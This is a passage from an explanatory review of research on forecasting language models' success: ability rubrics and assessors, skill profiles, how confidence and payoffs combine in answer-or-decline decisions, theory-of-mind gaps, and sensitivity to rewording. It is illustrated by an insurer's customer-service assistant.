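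Ability scores above 5 are less certain. The strongest models still answered more than half of the level 5 questions, so the level at which their success would fall to 50 percent is beyond the range of the data. To extend the curve past level 5, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and gave that assumption half the total weight in the fit. A score of 6 or 7 therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

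### Two ways to use the ratings

To show how a forecast works, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure, because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. They would predict success only if the system had more of the second ability or the question demanded less of it.

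The supplement turns this comparison into a formula. For each ability a and demand d, it calculates

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

and then averages the results, together with unguessability. Leaving unguessability out, the four abilities in the example give chances of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which would be a forecast of success. Their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 0.52. Only a rule that takes the lowest of the four would clearly predict failure. So the example assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, while the formula allows it to do so in part.

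The main results come from a different predictor, called an assessor, which is a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each language model has its own assessor, which takes the 19 ratings of a question as input and learns from the model's past successes and failures which combinations of demands the model can handle. The assessor does not use the ability scores. It learns from the same record of answers as those scores, but it can pick up patterns that 18 separate scores leave out.

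The best version of the formula reached an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.838 for the assessors on familiar tasks. Guessing scores 0.5. An insurer forecasting from only the five assistants' published ability profiles should expect an AUROC closer to 0.757. To get 0.838, it needs each assistant's answers to thousands of rated questions.

### Results on unseen tasks and benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They evaluated the assessors on randomly held-out questions, where the assessor had seen others from the same task, then on held-out tasks and held-out benchmarks. They also tried smaller sets of ratings and two predictors that worked directly from the question text.

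| Information used by the predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 16 ratings of thinking and knowledge | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
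| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The last two rows come from the preprint, whose figures for the full set of ratings are within 0.001 of those in the *Nature* version.

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions predicted success on familiar tasks as well as the ratings did, but the ratings were better on unfamiliar tasks. Between familiar tasks and unseen benchmarks, the ratings' performance fell by 0.09 and the fine-tuned model's fell by 0.15. The predictor based on word vectors did no better than guessing on the unseen benchmarks. The two text-based predictors had probably learned which topics and phrasings went with failure in the benchmarks they were trained on, and those associations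 didn't hold on the unseen ones.

The assessors' probabilities were also well calibrated. When a well-calibrated assessor gives a set of questions a 70 percent chance of success, the model should answer about 70 percent of them correctly. In the preprint, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on unseen benchmarks. For the fine-tuned language model, the gaps were 4 and 12 points.

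An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but leaves many errors undetected. Suppose a tenth of the insurer's replies would be wrong, and it passes the riskiest fifth of questions to staff. If the risk scores of right and wrong replies follow bell curves of equal width, the insurer would catch about half of the mistakes with an AUROC of 0.75 and nearly two thirds with an AUROC of 0.84. Choosing the same number of questions at random would catch one fifth.

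The insurer might do worse than this calculation suggests. The 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so an assessor gains some of its AUROC by separating olympiad problems from questions about dates. Customers' questions about travel policies are much more alike, so the same assessor may be poor at telling the hard ones from the easy ones.

The forecasts also became much worse for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 was 0.853 on familiar tasks, 0.811 on unseen tasks and 0.710 on unseen benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, it was 0.882, 0.852 and 0.826. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and a lack of overlap between many benchmarks' demands, which leave parts of the range uncovered when a benchmark is held out. They expect more varied questions to restore the accuracy, but they haven't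 shown that this works.

All 15 models are now old, with the newest dating from around the turn of 2025. The oldest, Babbage-002, answered only 10 percent of the questions correctly, while o1 answered 84 percent. Current models are far stronger, so an evaluator repeating the procedure with them would need harder questions, since an assessor can't learn much about failure from a model that rarely fails. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the results for o1 are probably a better guide to them than those for GPT-4o.

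### How much the subskills contribute

Three of the 19 ratings (atypicality, volume and unguessability) measure how unfamiliar a question is, how long it is and how hard its answer is to guess, rather than the skills it requires. Their predictive power is evidence about how people build benchmarks, and doesn't support inferring success from subskills.

On unseen benchmarks, these three ratings alone reach an AUROC of 0.644, which is 0.144 above guessing. The full set is 0.247 above guessing, and removing these three lowers the AUROC by only 0.016. The drop is small because the three overlap with the ratings of thinking and knowledge. Questions that demand difficult reasoning also tend to be long and unusual, so either group of ratings can substitute for the other. Roughly two fifths of the full set's advantage over guessing depends on the ratings of thinking and knowledge, about half could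 come from either group, and the small remainder depends on these three.

Unguessability was one of the two most useful ratings for all three families of models, but it mainly separates multiple-choice questions from open ones. The insurer's customers don't offer a list of answers, so the rating would be nearly the same for every ticket and would add almost nothing to the prediction.

Comparing the rubrics with a general difficulty rating tests them harder. GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, using a prompt that mentioned no subskills. On familiar tasks, a predictor using only this rating scored 0.729, well below the 0.838 for the full set of ratings. On unseen benchmarks it scored 0.699, only 0.048 below the full set. Adding a rating of the kind of work each question involved, such as summarising or retrieving information, raised that score to 0.711.

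The rubrics improved forecasts far more for some models than for others. On unseen benchmarks, forecasts for GPT-4o scored 0.83 with the full set of ratings and 0.73 with the difficulty rating alone. For the six reasoning models, the averages were 0.70 and 0.69, and the difficulty rating alone did slightly better for two of them. So in the setting that most resembles a new deployment, separate subskill ratings added almost nothing to forecasts for reasoning models, the kind that companies now use most.

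The rubrics can still help explain failures. The insurer can't tell from a difficulty rating of 4 whether a question is hard because of its legal content or because the relevant date is buried in the third paragraph. If the problem is the buried date, the insurer could ask customers to fill in a form. But a profile that explains failures may not predict them much better than a general rating does, so explanation and prediction each need their own evidence.

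The results also don't identify a fixed set of essential subskills. Assessors using only six ratings scored just 0.005 lower on unseen benchmarks. The six were recognising the limits of one's knowledge, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. But the most useful ratings differed between model families. Logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models and was not among the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. An evaluator who drops a subskill because it didn't help with earlier models may therefore need it for later ones.

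GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the easiest model to predict, so its ratings might reflect what is hard for it in particular. To test this, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rate the questions instead. GPT-4o remained the most predictable model, and the average AUROC on familiar tasks barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.835. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the rater, the average fell to 0.803, so the method requires a fairly capable rater.

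Some changes of wording alter the ratings. The customer's long message about her father would probably rate higher than the exam paragraph for volume and for identifying relevant information, so the assessor could predict a lower chance of success. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar phrasings of a question usually receive the same ratings. If the assistant answers one correctly and the other wrongly, the method can't predict the difference.

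### Learning the skills from data

Writing rubrics takes expert judgement, and the choice of 18 is open to dispute. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. The model produced 13,276 different phrases, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 100 skills. Three human judges checked 780 question-skill pairs, and in 83.6 percent of them a majority agreed that the question required the skill.

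The researchers then used the answers of 3,811 openly available models, all from 2025 or earlier, to estimate each model's mastery of each skill. They used a statistical method from educational testing that diagnoses what a pupil has and hasn't learned. For each skill a question requires, the method subtracts the question's difficulty from the model's mastery. A small neural network then turns these differences into a probability of success. The network has no negative weights, so greater mastery can never lower that probability.

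The profiles are stable. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average. IRTNet, a rival method with unnamed abilities, gave correlations near zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated the results to match one another as closely as possible.

SkillEval predicts a model's overall accuracy much better than its answers to individual questions. On a held-out fifth of the questions, SkillEval's forecasts of each model's overall accuracy correlated with the actual results at 0.989, and at 0.977 for the mathematics questions alone. For individual answers to the same questions, its AUROC was only 0.72. IRTNet did better on individual answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its forecasts of accuracy in mathematics correlated with the results at only 0.852.

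Even the correlation of 0.989 is less impressive than it looks. The 3,811 models vary widely in strength, which raises correlations, and the held-out questions came from benchmarks on which every model had already answered other questions. Counting correct answers to those other questions can predict scores nearly as well. In a test with 200 new models, benchmark scores estimated from 500 randomly chosen answers were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with SkillEval and 5.2 with plain counting.

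The profiles are more useful when few answers are available. With 100 random answers, the average error was 6.1 points for SkillEval and 10.7 for counting. Choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers achieved the same 6.1-point error with only 20 questions. An insurer that pays staff to grade every trial reply would save money this way if its questions resemble those the method was trained on.

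The same test suggests that a model's own profile contributes very little to forecasts of its individual answers. When the researchers used the average profile of earlier models for a new model that had not yet answered anything, the AUROC was 0.682. When they estimated the new model's own profile from all 7,618 available answers, the AUROC rose to 0.693. Nearly all of the predictive power came from knowing which questions are hard for models in general.

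Arda and colleagues also tested whether the 100 skill scores add information beyond simpler scores. Mastery estimates correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on new questions that required the same skill. When the researchers held a model's overall accuracy constant, the average partial correlation was 0.35, but randomly reassigning questions to skills still produced 0.22. When they held constant the model's accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks, the partial correlation fell to 0.02. An evaluator who already has the subtask scores would therefore gain almost nothing from using the skill profile to predict how a model will do on new questions from those subtasks.

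### When the benchmark is new

SkillEval did no better than guessing in its hardest test. The researchers trained it on three of the five benchmarks and applied it to the other two, MuSR, which consists of long reasoning puzzles, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits. The AUROC for the two together was 0.469.

In a practical exercise, the method picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success on each question. On MuSR its picks were right 47.0 percent of the time, about the same as always using the model with the best training record. On IFEval they were right 41.0 percent of the time, compared with 43.7 percent for picking models at random and 73.1 percent for always using the best model. Part of the reason is that IFEval uses 14 skills that the other three benchmarks had no questions for. But only 23 percent of IFEval's questions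 involve a skill that lacked training questions, so most of the failure must have another cause.

SkillEval estimates a question's difficulty from a numerical summary of its text, much as the weakest predictor tested by Zhou and colleagues did with word vectors. On unseen benchmarks the two scored almost the same, 0.469 and 0.480. ADeLe instead has a language model rate each new question against fixed descriptions of what makes questions hard, so even a question from an unknown benchmark gets a meaningful rating. The comparison is loose, because the two projects used different models and questions, and SkillEval was trained on only three benchmarks. Still, it fits the finding that a single difficulty rating predicted success on unseen benchmarks nearly as well as all the rubrics did. A competent judgement of how hard a question is seems to carry over best to new material.

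This is a reason for the insurer to rate its own tickets with ADeLe's rubrics, using a plain difficulty rating as the baseline, and to add a few hundred of its own graded tickets to the training data. Arda and colleagues similarly advise that deployments include the target kind of benchmark in training instead of relying on transfer.

### Correct answers and chosen actions

Both methods forecast whether a model's answer will be correct, not which of several available actions it will choose. Zhou and colleagues selected only questions with an objectively correct answer, and excluded tasks with more than one valid answer because an automatic grader can't mark them reliably. Even for a multiple-choice question, a forecast that the model will fail doesn't indicate which wrong option it will pick.

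The insurer may learn that its assistant has a 70 percent chance of reading the clause on earlier illness correctly. Two assistants could share that figure, and the same profile on all 18 rubrics, even if one answers every customer and the other passes every doubtful case to staff. The rubric for recognising the limits of one's knowledge doesn't distinguish them, because it rates how much a question requires that skill. The ability score is calculated from correct answers, so it doesn't show what a model does when it is unsure either.

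An evaluator could try to close this gap by scoring decisions as correct or incorrect. If the stated payoffs favour passing the question on, an assistant that passes it on succeeds. With only two possible actions, predicting whether the assistant succeeds would then also predict which action it takes. However, the evaluator would need to know the right decision in advance and have training data on choices with stated payoffs. None of ADeLe's 18 rubrics covers weighing payoffs.

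Another obstacle is mathematical, because ADeLe's curves assume that more ability always helps. That holds for capabilities but not for propensities such as readiness to ask for help, so a single 50 percent point can't describe a propensity. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's co-authors, names propensities as a future extension of the method, which would require curves of a different shape.

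## Whether separate subskills add up to a sound decision

A forecast that an assistant will read a policy correctly covers only one of the three subskills in the insurer's case. Whether the assistant makes a sound decision also depends on the other two and on how well it combines all three.

### The arithmetic of combined skills

If errors are independent, the success rates for subskills multiply, as they do for the links in the chain of inference. If the assistant gets each of the three subskills right in 90 percent of cases, it then gets all three right in about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figure is 90 percent if every error falls on the same difficult tickets, and 70 percent if no ticket has more than one error. A result below 70 percent would mean that some skill works less well in combination than it did in its own test, or that the tickets are harder than the test items.

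Not every error spoils a decision, however. An error in confidence does harm only if it changes what the assistant does. Suppose a right answer to a customer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and passing the question to staff scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, the average value of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure.

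On one kind of ticket, the assistant is right 70 percent of the time but reports a confidence of 85 percent. It answers because it estimates that answering is worth 0.25 points, but the true value is −0.5 points. Its separate results would not have alarmed an evaluator, since it gets most of these questions right, its confidence is off by 15 percentage points, and it reasons about payoffs correctly. But the insurer would have done better with an assistant that answered none of these tickets.

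The size of the error in confidence does not reliably predict how many points the assistant loses. If the assistant had reported 50 percent, its error would have been larger, at 20 percentage points, but it would have passed the tickets on and lost no points. Confidence that is correct on average can also be useless for deciding which tickets to answer. Suppose half the tickets are easy, with a 95 percent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 45 percent chance. An assistant that can tell them apart answers only the easy ones and averages 0.375 points per ticket. An assistant that reports 70 percent for every ticket has no average error, but it passes every ticket on and scores 0.

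Two errors can also cancel out. If the overconfident assistant overestimates the penalty and answers only when it is 90 percent sure, it passes the tickets on and scores 0. If the insurer then corrects the assistant's reasoning about payoffs, the assistant starts answering and loses half a point per ticket. An evaluator who adds up subskill scores would count the correction as an improvement.

### Solving, judging confidence and weighing payoffs

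Wu and colleagues measured how real models combine these three skills. They gave six models from 2024 questions from medical licensing exams, a general knowledge exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under two scoring rules, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. Under two others, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. Declining to answer always scored 0, so answering was justified only when a model's confidence was above 89, 80, 20 and 11 percent, respectively. Every question had four options, so under the last two rules even a random guess would score above 0 on average.

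The models answered too often under some scoring rules and declined too often under others. Wu and colleagues added a rule under which a wrong answer lost a point and a right one earned nothing, so answering could never score higher than declining. Under this rule, the models still declined only 6 to 42 percent of the GPQA questions. They also declined some questions when there was no penalty for wrong answers.

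To test the payoff reasoning alone, the researchers replaced the exam question with 100 versions of a gamble in which one of four boxes holds a prize. Under the extreme rule, the models now declined 93 to 99 percent of the time. Part of the difference may come from overconfidence, because answering an exam question carries no expected penalty if the answer is treated as certain. But the models got only about half of the GPQA questions right, so that confidence would have been far too high.

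The researchers then split the task into three separate calls to the model. In the first, the model answered the question. In the second, it estimated the chance that this answer was right. In the third, it received that estimate and the payoffs and decided whether to answer. For comparison, they also listed the same three steps in a single prompt. These are the average points per question when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 8:

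| Prompt | Medical exam | General knowledge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Only the separate calls made much difference, mainly because they led the models to use the payoffs. On GPQA, accuracy was 46 percent with the steps in one prompt and 48 percent with separate calls, but the share of responses that calculated an expected value rose from 9 to 50 percent. On the medical questions, scores improved even though the confidence estimates became less accurate.

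Even the best results in the table are poor, since a model that declined every question would have scored 0. GPT-4o's results suggest that overconfidence is the reason. With separate calls on GPQA, it scored better under the harsher rule, averaging −0.05 points when a wrong answer lost 8 points and −1.12 when it lost 4. GPT-4o was right about half the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 31 percentage points on average. If it typically claimed to be about 85 percent sure, it would have declined under the harsher rule, which requires 89 percent, and answered under the milder one, which requires 80. In that case, it failed for the same reason as the insurer's assistant, by applying the correct rule to an inflated confidence.

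Separate calls also slightly lowered the average score when guessing was worthwhile, because the models declined more often. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline in such cases. An insurer could do that only if it already knew which tickets were low-risk, and it may want the assistant to work that out.

Reasoning models also had this problem. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 4 and the models were not told the payoffs, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, scored −0.50 and −0.49 on GPQA. This implies about 70 percent accuracy, and so the same loss as the insurer's imaginary assistant. Stating the payoffs barely changed the scores (−0.54 and −0.47), whereas using separate calls raised them to −0.06 and −0.17.

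Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same in ten models, including the newer GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. A right answer earned 1 point, declining scored 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never declined, even at penalties that made declining the better choice for most questions. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B's confidence does predict when it declines.

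Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the payoff rule to its stated confidence. They divided scores by one plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the program would have raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. On a harder selection of GPQA questions, where both models were much more accurate, the average gain over all penalties was only 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash.

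The insurer could add such a program to its assistant with a few lines of code. The program would take over the payoff reasoning, but it couldn't correct inflated confidence, which is why the scores on the hardest questions stayed below zero.

### Supplying one step at a time

When a model fails a task with many steps, an evaluator may want to know which step caused the failure. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) identifies that step by supplying the answers to the steps in order until the model succeeds. The name stands for "scaffolded task design", where "scaffolded" refers to the worked steps, not to the software around an agent.

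A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, first breaks a problem into steps and solves each one. It then rewrites the problem with the first step solved, then with the first two solved, and so on. In one example, a woman sells the eggs she doesn't use herself. The steps are to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total, and multiply the remainder by the price. If a model fails when given the sum but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction, it can do the multiplication alone but not the subtraction and multiplication together in this problem. The researchers kept only problems that the larger model solved in every version. They also asked the steps as separate questions to score each skill alone.

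They applied the method to six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one group of 61 problems about time, a model has to convert units, do two calculations with durations, convert the result back, and present it in a fixed format. Granite 8B scored higher than Qwen 3B on each of the three skills tested separately (0.60, 0.69 and 0.66, against 0.51, 0.54 and 0.55). But it solved only 21 percent of the problems without help, while Qwen 3B solved 46 percent, so the separate scores ranked the two models in the wrong order.

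An and colleagues conclude that failures often come from interactions between skills, but some of their evidence has a simpler explanation. In problems about finding free meeting times, Qwen 7B succeeded in 22 percent of cases when it was given the overlaps between schedules, and in 44 percent when it was also given the number of available slots. If a model gets a step right half the time, giving it the correct result for that step will double its success even if the skills don't interact. Qwen 7B counted slots correctly only 29 percent of the time when tested on counting alone, so weak counting alone could explain the improvement.

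Scores for separate skills can also be too low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the six models solved 78 to 94 percent of the whole problems but scored only 11 to 29 percent on "extracting quantitative data from text", a skill every such problem requires. The separate questions may have lacked necessary context, or asked for answers in a form that was hard to grade.

Multiplying such scores can therefore give a badly wrong forecast. For the 61 time problems, Qwen 7B's scores for the five steps were all about 0.7, which would predict a success rate of 17 percent if errors were independent. The model solved 67 percent. To avoid this, the insurer should take its subskill items from the same tickets it uses to test whole decisions. If the assistant fails on a ticket, the insurer can then supply the correct reading of the clause, or the correct probability, and see whether the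 decision improves.

### Correct verdicts without the expected skills

A model can also succeed at a whole task while failing at what look like its parts. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) tested this with logical arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A logician can check validity by translating the sentences into formulas (symbolisation) and looking for a countermodel, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

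For example, if all raths are uffish and Zindle is uffish, Zindle need not be a rath. A countermodel can have two uffish creatures, a rath and Zindle, who is not a rath. The researchers used nonsense words like these in half of the symbolisation and validity problems so that models couldn't rely on world knowledge. Models performed about as well on these problems as on those with ordinary English words.

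GPT-4o picked the conclusions that followed from the premises in 86.3 percent of problems, but built a correct countermodel in only 10.0 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95.2 and 13.3 percent. Choosing from six listed conclusions is easier than constructing an answer, which may explain some of the gap. Formatting errors explain little of it, because a program checked the meaning of each countermodel and accepted different notations, and 73 percent of the failed countermodels were properly formed but did not refute the argument.

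These models evidently reach many correct verdicts by some method other than the one logic textbooks teach. A high score for judging arguments is therefore weak evidence that a model can show why a bad argument fails. The insurer's assistant might correctly tell a customer that her argument for cover doesn't work, but be unable to produce a counterexample for a colleague to check.

The gap had closed in o3, a reasoning model from 2025, which scored 98.8 percent on validity, 98.7 percent on countermodels and 95.3 percent on symbolisation. Current models are stronger, so they probably do at least as well on these problems. But the test uses a deliberately simple part of formal logic, so the result may not hold for longer arguments in ordinary prose.

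Rabern and colleagues also examined whether training a model on subskills improves its performance on the full task. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on 100,000 symbolisation problems and 100,000 countermodel problems. Its accuracy rose from 8.3 to 95.7 percent on symbolisation and from 0 to 22.7 percent on countermodels. Its accuracy on validity fell from 36.7 to 21.3 percent, mostly because the trained model often produced long derivations without choosing a conclusion. Among the responses that did choose one, accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 37.7 percent before training and 35.0 percent after. The training included no validity problems, so the model had no examples of how to use its new skills to judge validity. A developer who trains an assistant on the subskills where it scored badly could get the same result.

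### Knowing what others believe and acting on it

When the insurer's assistant passes a ticket to a colleague, it has to consider what the colleague doesn't know, such as the date the customer mentioned in an earlier message. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, believe or want "theory of mind". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this ability in language models and follows Riemer and colleagues in distinguishing two forms. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's thoughts or behaviour, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model with functional theory of mind would start playing paper, while a model with only the literal form could predict rock every time and still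 play scissors.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Akata and colleagues found such a gap in GPT-4. Two players repeatedly choose between two options. Both do better if they choose the same one, but each prefers a different option, so people usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict this alternation when asked, but it chose its preferred option in every round. It coordinated much better when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Like the separate calls for solving, confidence and payoffs, this procedure gives the model the result of one skill when it needs to use another.

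Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, placed two simulated agents in a room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew which box it was and had to help or mislead the other through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. Telling the first agent to reason about the other's beliefs did not reliably change its behaviour to fit the instruction. The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters, so the finding is weak evidence about stronger models. The study also had no human results for comparison.

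In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven stronger models, including GPT-5.4. Teams of agents had to complete household tasks, such as moving an object to the right cabinet. Each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. The researchers removed tasks that agents failed even with full information, so that physical difficulty would not explain failures. After each attempt, they asked the agents what their partners knew.

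On the hard tasks, the models on average answered 45 percent of the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly but succeeded in about 5 percent of their attempts at the tasks. No model succeeded at any hard task in all three attempts. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In some of those 37, an agent sent a vital fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess.

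The method used to build the hard tasks probably exaggerates the gap. The program that wrote them worked mostly from examples that leading models had failed, so it favoured tasks that were difficult to carry out, whether or not the knowledge questions were difficult. On the standard tasks, the pattern sometimes reversed. Gemini-Pro completed 39 percent of them but answered only 28 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 percent on both. A test of stated beliefs may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model acts.

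The gap also varies greatly between models. *DialToM* (2026) compares how well 14 models infer speakers' mental states with how well they use those states to forecast a conversation. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the gap was 0.24 to 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.87 to 0.90 for DeepSeek V3. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 0.11 on one set of conversations, but that was because it did little better than chance at both tasks.

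More reasoning closed the gap in formal logic but has not done so in social tasks. van Duijn and colleagues report that reasoning models did worse than older models in Decrypto, a word-guessing game that depends on judging what a partner will understand. In other tests of theory of mind, accuracy tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much of the problem remains in those models.

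Some failures that look like poor use of beliefs have other causes. *ToMAS* (2026) warns that coordination failures between agents can come from communication rules, tools or system design. If the insurer's assistant passes a colleague a ticket without the date of the father's illness, the insurer can ask the assistant what the colleague knows. If it correctly replies that the colleague hasn't seen the date, it failed to act on what it knew, unless the handover form had no space for the date.

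## What rewording and framing do to answers and choices

Most of the scores described so far come from questions in a single wording. The insurer's customers use their own words, so the insurer needs to know how much its assistant's behaviour depends on the wording. When a question has a correct answer, an evaluator can count how often a rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one. A choice such as whether to take a gamble may have no correct answer, because it depends on how much risk a person will accept. In that case, the evaluator can only check whether the model makes the same choice when the same options are reworded.

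### Shuffling and rewriting the facts

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a very simple logical task to find out which changes of wording matter. Each question describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people through facts about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A program generates the questions and their answers. It also writes a second version of each question by restating some facts the other way round, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". This changes neither the meaning nor the correct answer.

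In one experiment, the researchers varied how the second version differed from the first. GPT-4.1 answered 93.1 percent of the first versions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 94.1 percent. For the second version, the table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that matched the model's first answer.

| Second version | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-4.1, same answer | GPT-5, correct | GPT-5, same answer |
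|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 93.4 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Facts in a new order | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| Half the facts turned around | 90.3 | 89.9 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| All the facts turned around | 84.1 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| All turned around, in a new order | 84.1 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 81.2 |

Shuffling the facts changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Restating every fact the other way around lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Accuracy was lowest when every fact used "behind" while the question still asked who was "in front", so the models may partly be matching phrases.

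The insurer's customer could write that her father fell ill before she bought the policy, or that she bought the policy after he fell ill. If insurance questions follow the same pattern, this choice of wording affects the model's answer more than whether she mentions the illness in the first paragraph or the third.

The words used for the relation also affect accuracy. When Jiang and Zhai described the same lines with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93 to 71 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81 to 86 percent. GPT-4.1 dropped from second to fourth among the six models in the study, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from third to first. Part of GPT-4.1's problem was a bias towards answering yes. It did so on 78 percent of the left-right questions, although the correct answer was no for half of them. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings hardly changed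 under paraphrase, but they averaged over thousands of varied questions, where trouble with one pair of words has little effect on the average.

Negation affected some models more than others. For example, a negation can reword "Bob is behind Amy", said of people in a line, as "Bob is not in front of Amy" without changing the meaning. Qwen3.5-27B repeated its answer to 82 percent of questions when it received the identical text again, 75 percent when the facts were turned around, and 60 percent when they were reworded with a negation. The figures for GPT-5 were 97, 93 and 90 percent.

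### Equal scores from different answers

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change. Jiang and Zhai also added irrelevant facts about other people to the questions. For GPT-5-mini, 14.8 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 14.6 percent went from wrong to right, so the score fell by only 0.2 points.

Two accuracy figures can't reveal such changes. If a model answers a share A of the original questions and a share B of the reworded ones correctly, the share for which it gets both versions right can lie anywhere between two limits:

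lowest = A + B − 1 (or zero, if this is negative)

highest = the smaller of A and B

GPT-5-mini answered 70 percent of the original line questions and 72 percent of the reworded ones correctly. It got both versions right for 55 percent of the questions, but the two scores alone are consistent with any figure from 42 to 70 percent. To find the actual figure, an evaluator has to keep the answers to the two versions paired.

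Agreement between versions isn't enough either, because a model that always answers yes gets a perfect agreement score. Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads (components that pass information between words) in the small model Qwen3-8B. Agreement between the original and reworded versions rose from 81 to 93 percent, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points on the originals and 7.5 points on the rewordings. Evaluators therefore need to know how often both answers are right, both are wrong, and only one is right.

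### Separating wording from chance

GPT-5-mini changed its answer 21 percent of the time when it received the identical question twice, so the irrelevant facts did not cause all of its changed answers. An evaluator who asks each version only once can mistake this randomness for an effect of wording.

To separate the two, the evaluator can run each version several times. Suppose an assistant passes a ticket to staff with probability p under one wording and q under another. The chances that two runs will differ are then

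both runs with the first wording: 2p(1 − p)

both runs with the second wording: 2q(1 − q)

one run with each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average disagreement rate for runs with the same wording from the rate for runs with different wordings leaves (p − q)², where p and q are the rates at which the assistant passes the ticket on under each wording. If these rates are 90 percent and 60 percent, two runs with different wordings will disagree 42 percent of the time. Two runs with the same wording will disagree 33 percent of the time on average, so only 9 percentage points of the disagreement are due to the wording.

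GPT-5-mini changed 29 percent of its answers when the researchers added irrelevant facts, compared with 21 percent when it received the same text again. Chance therefore accounts for most of the changed answers, but the irrelevant facts still had a considerable effect. Disagreement rises with the square of the shift in probability, so a shift of 30 points adds only 9 points of disagreement. If the model's answers are about equally random with and without the irrelevant facts, the 8-point difference corresponds to a typical shift of nearly 30 points in the chance of a given answer.

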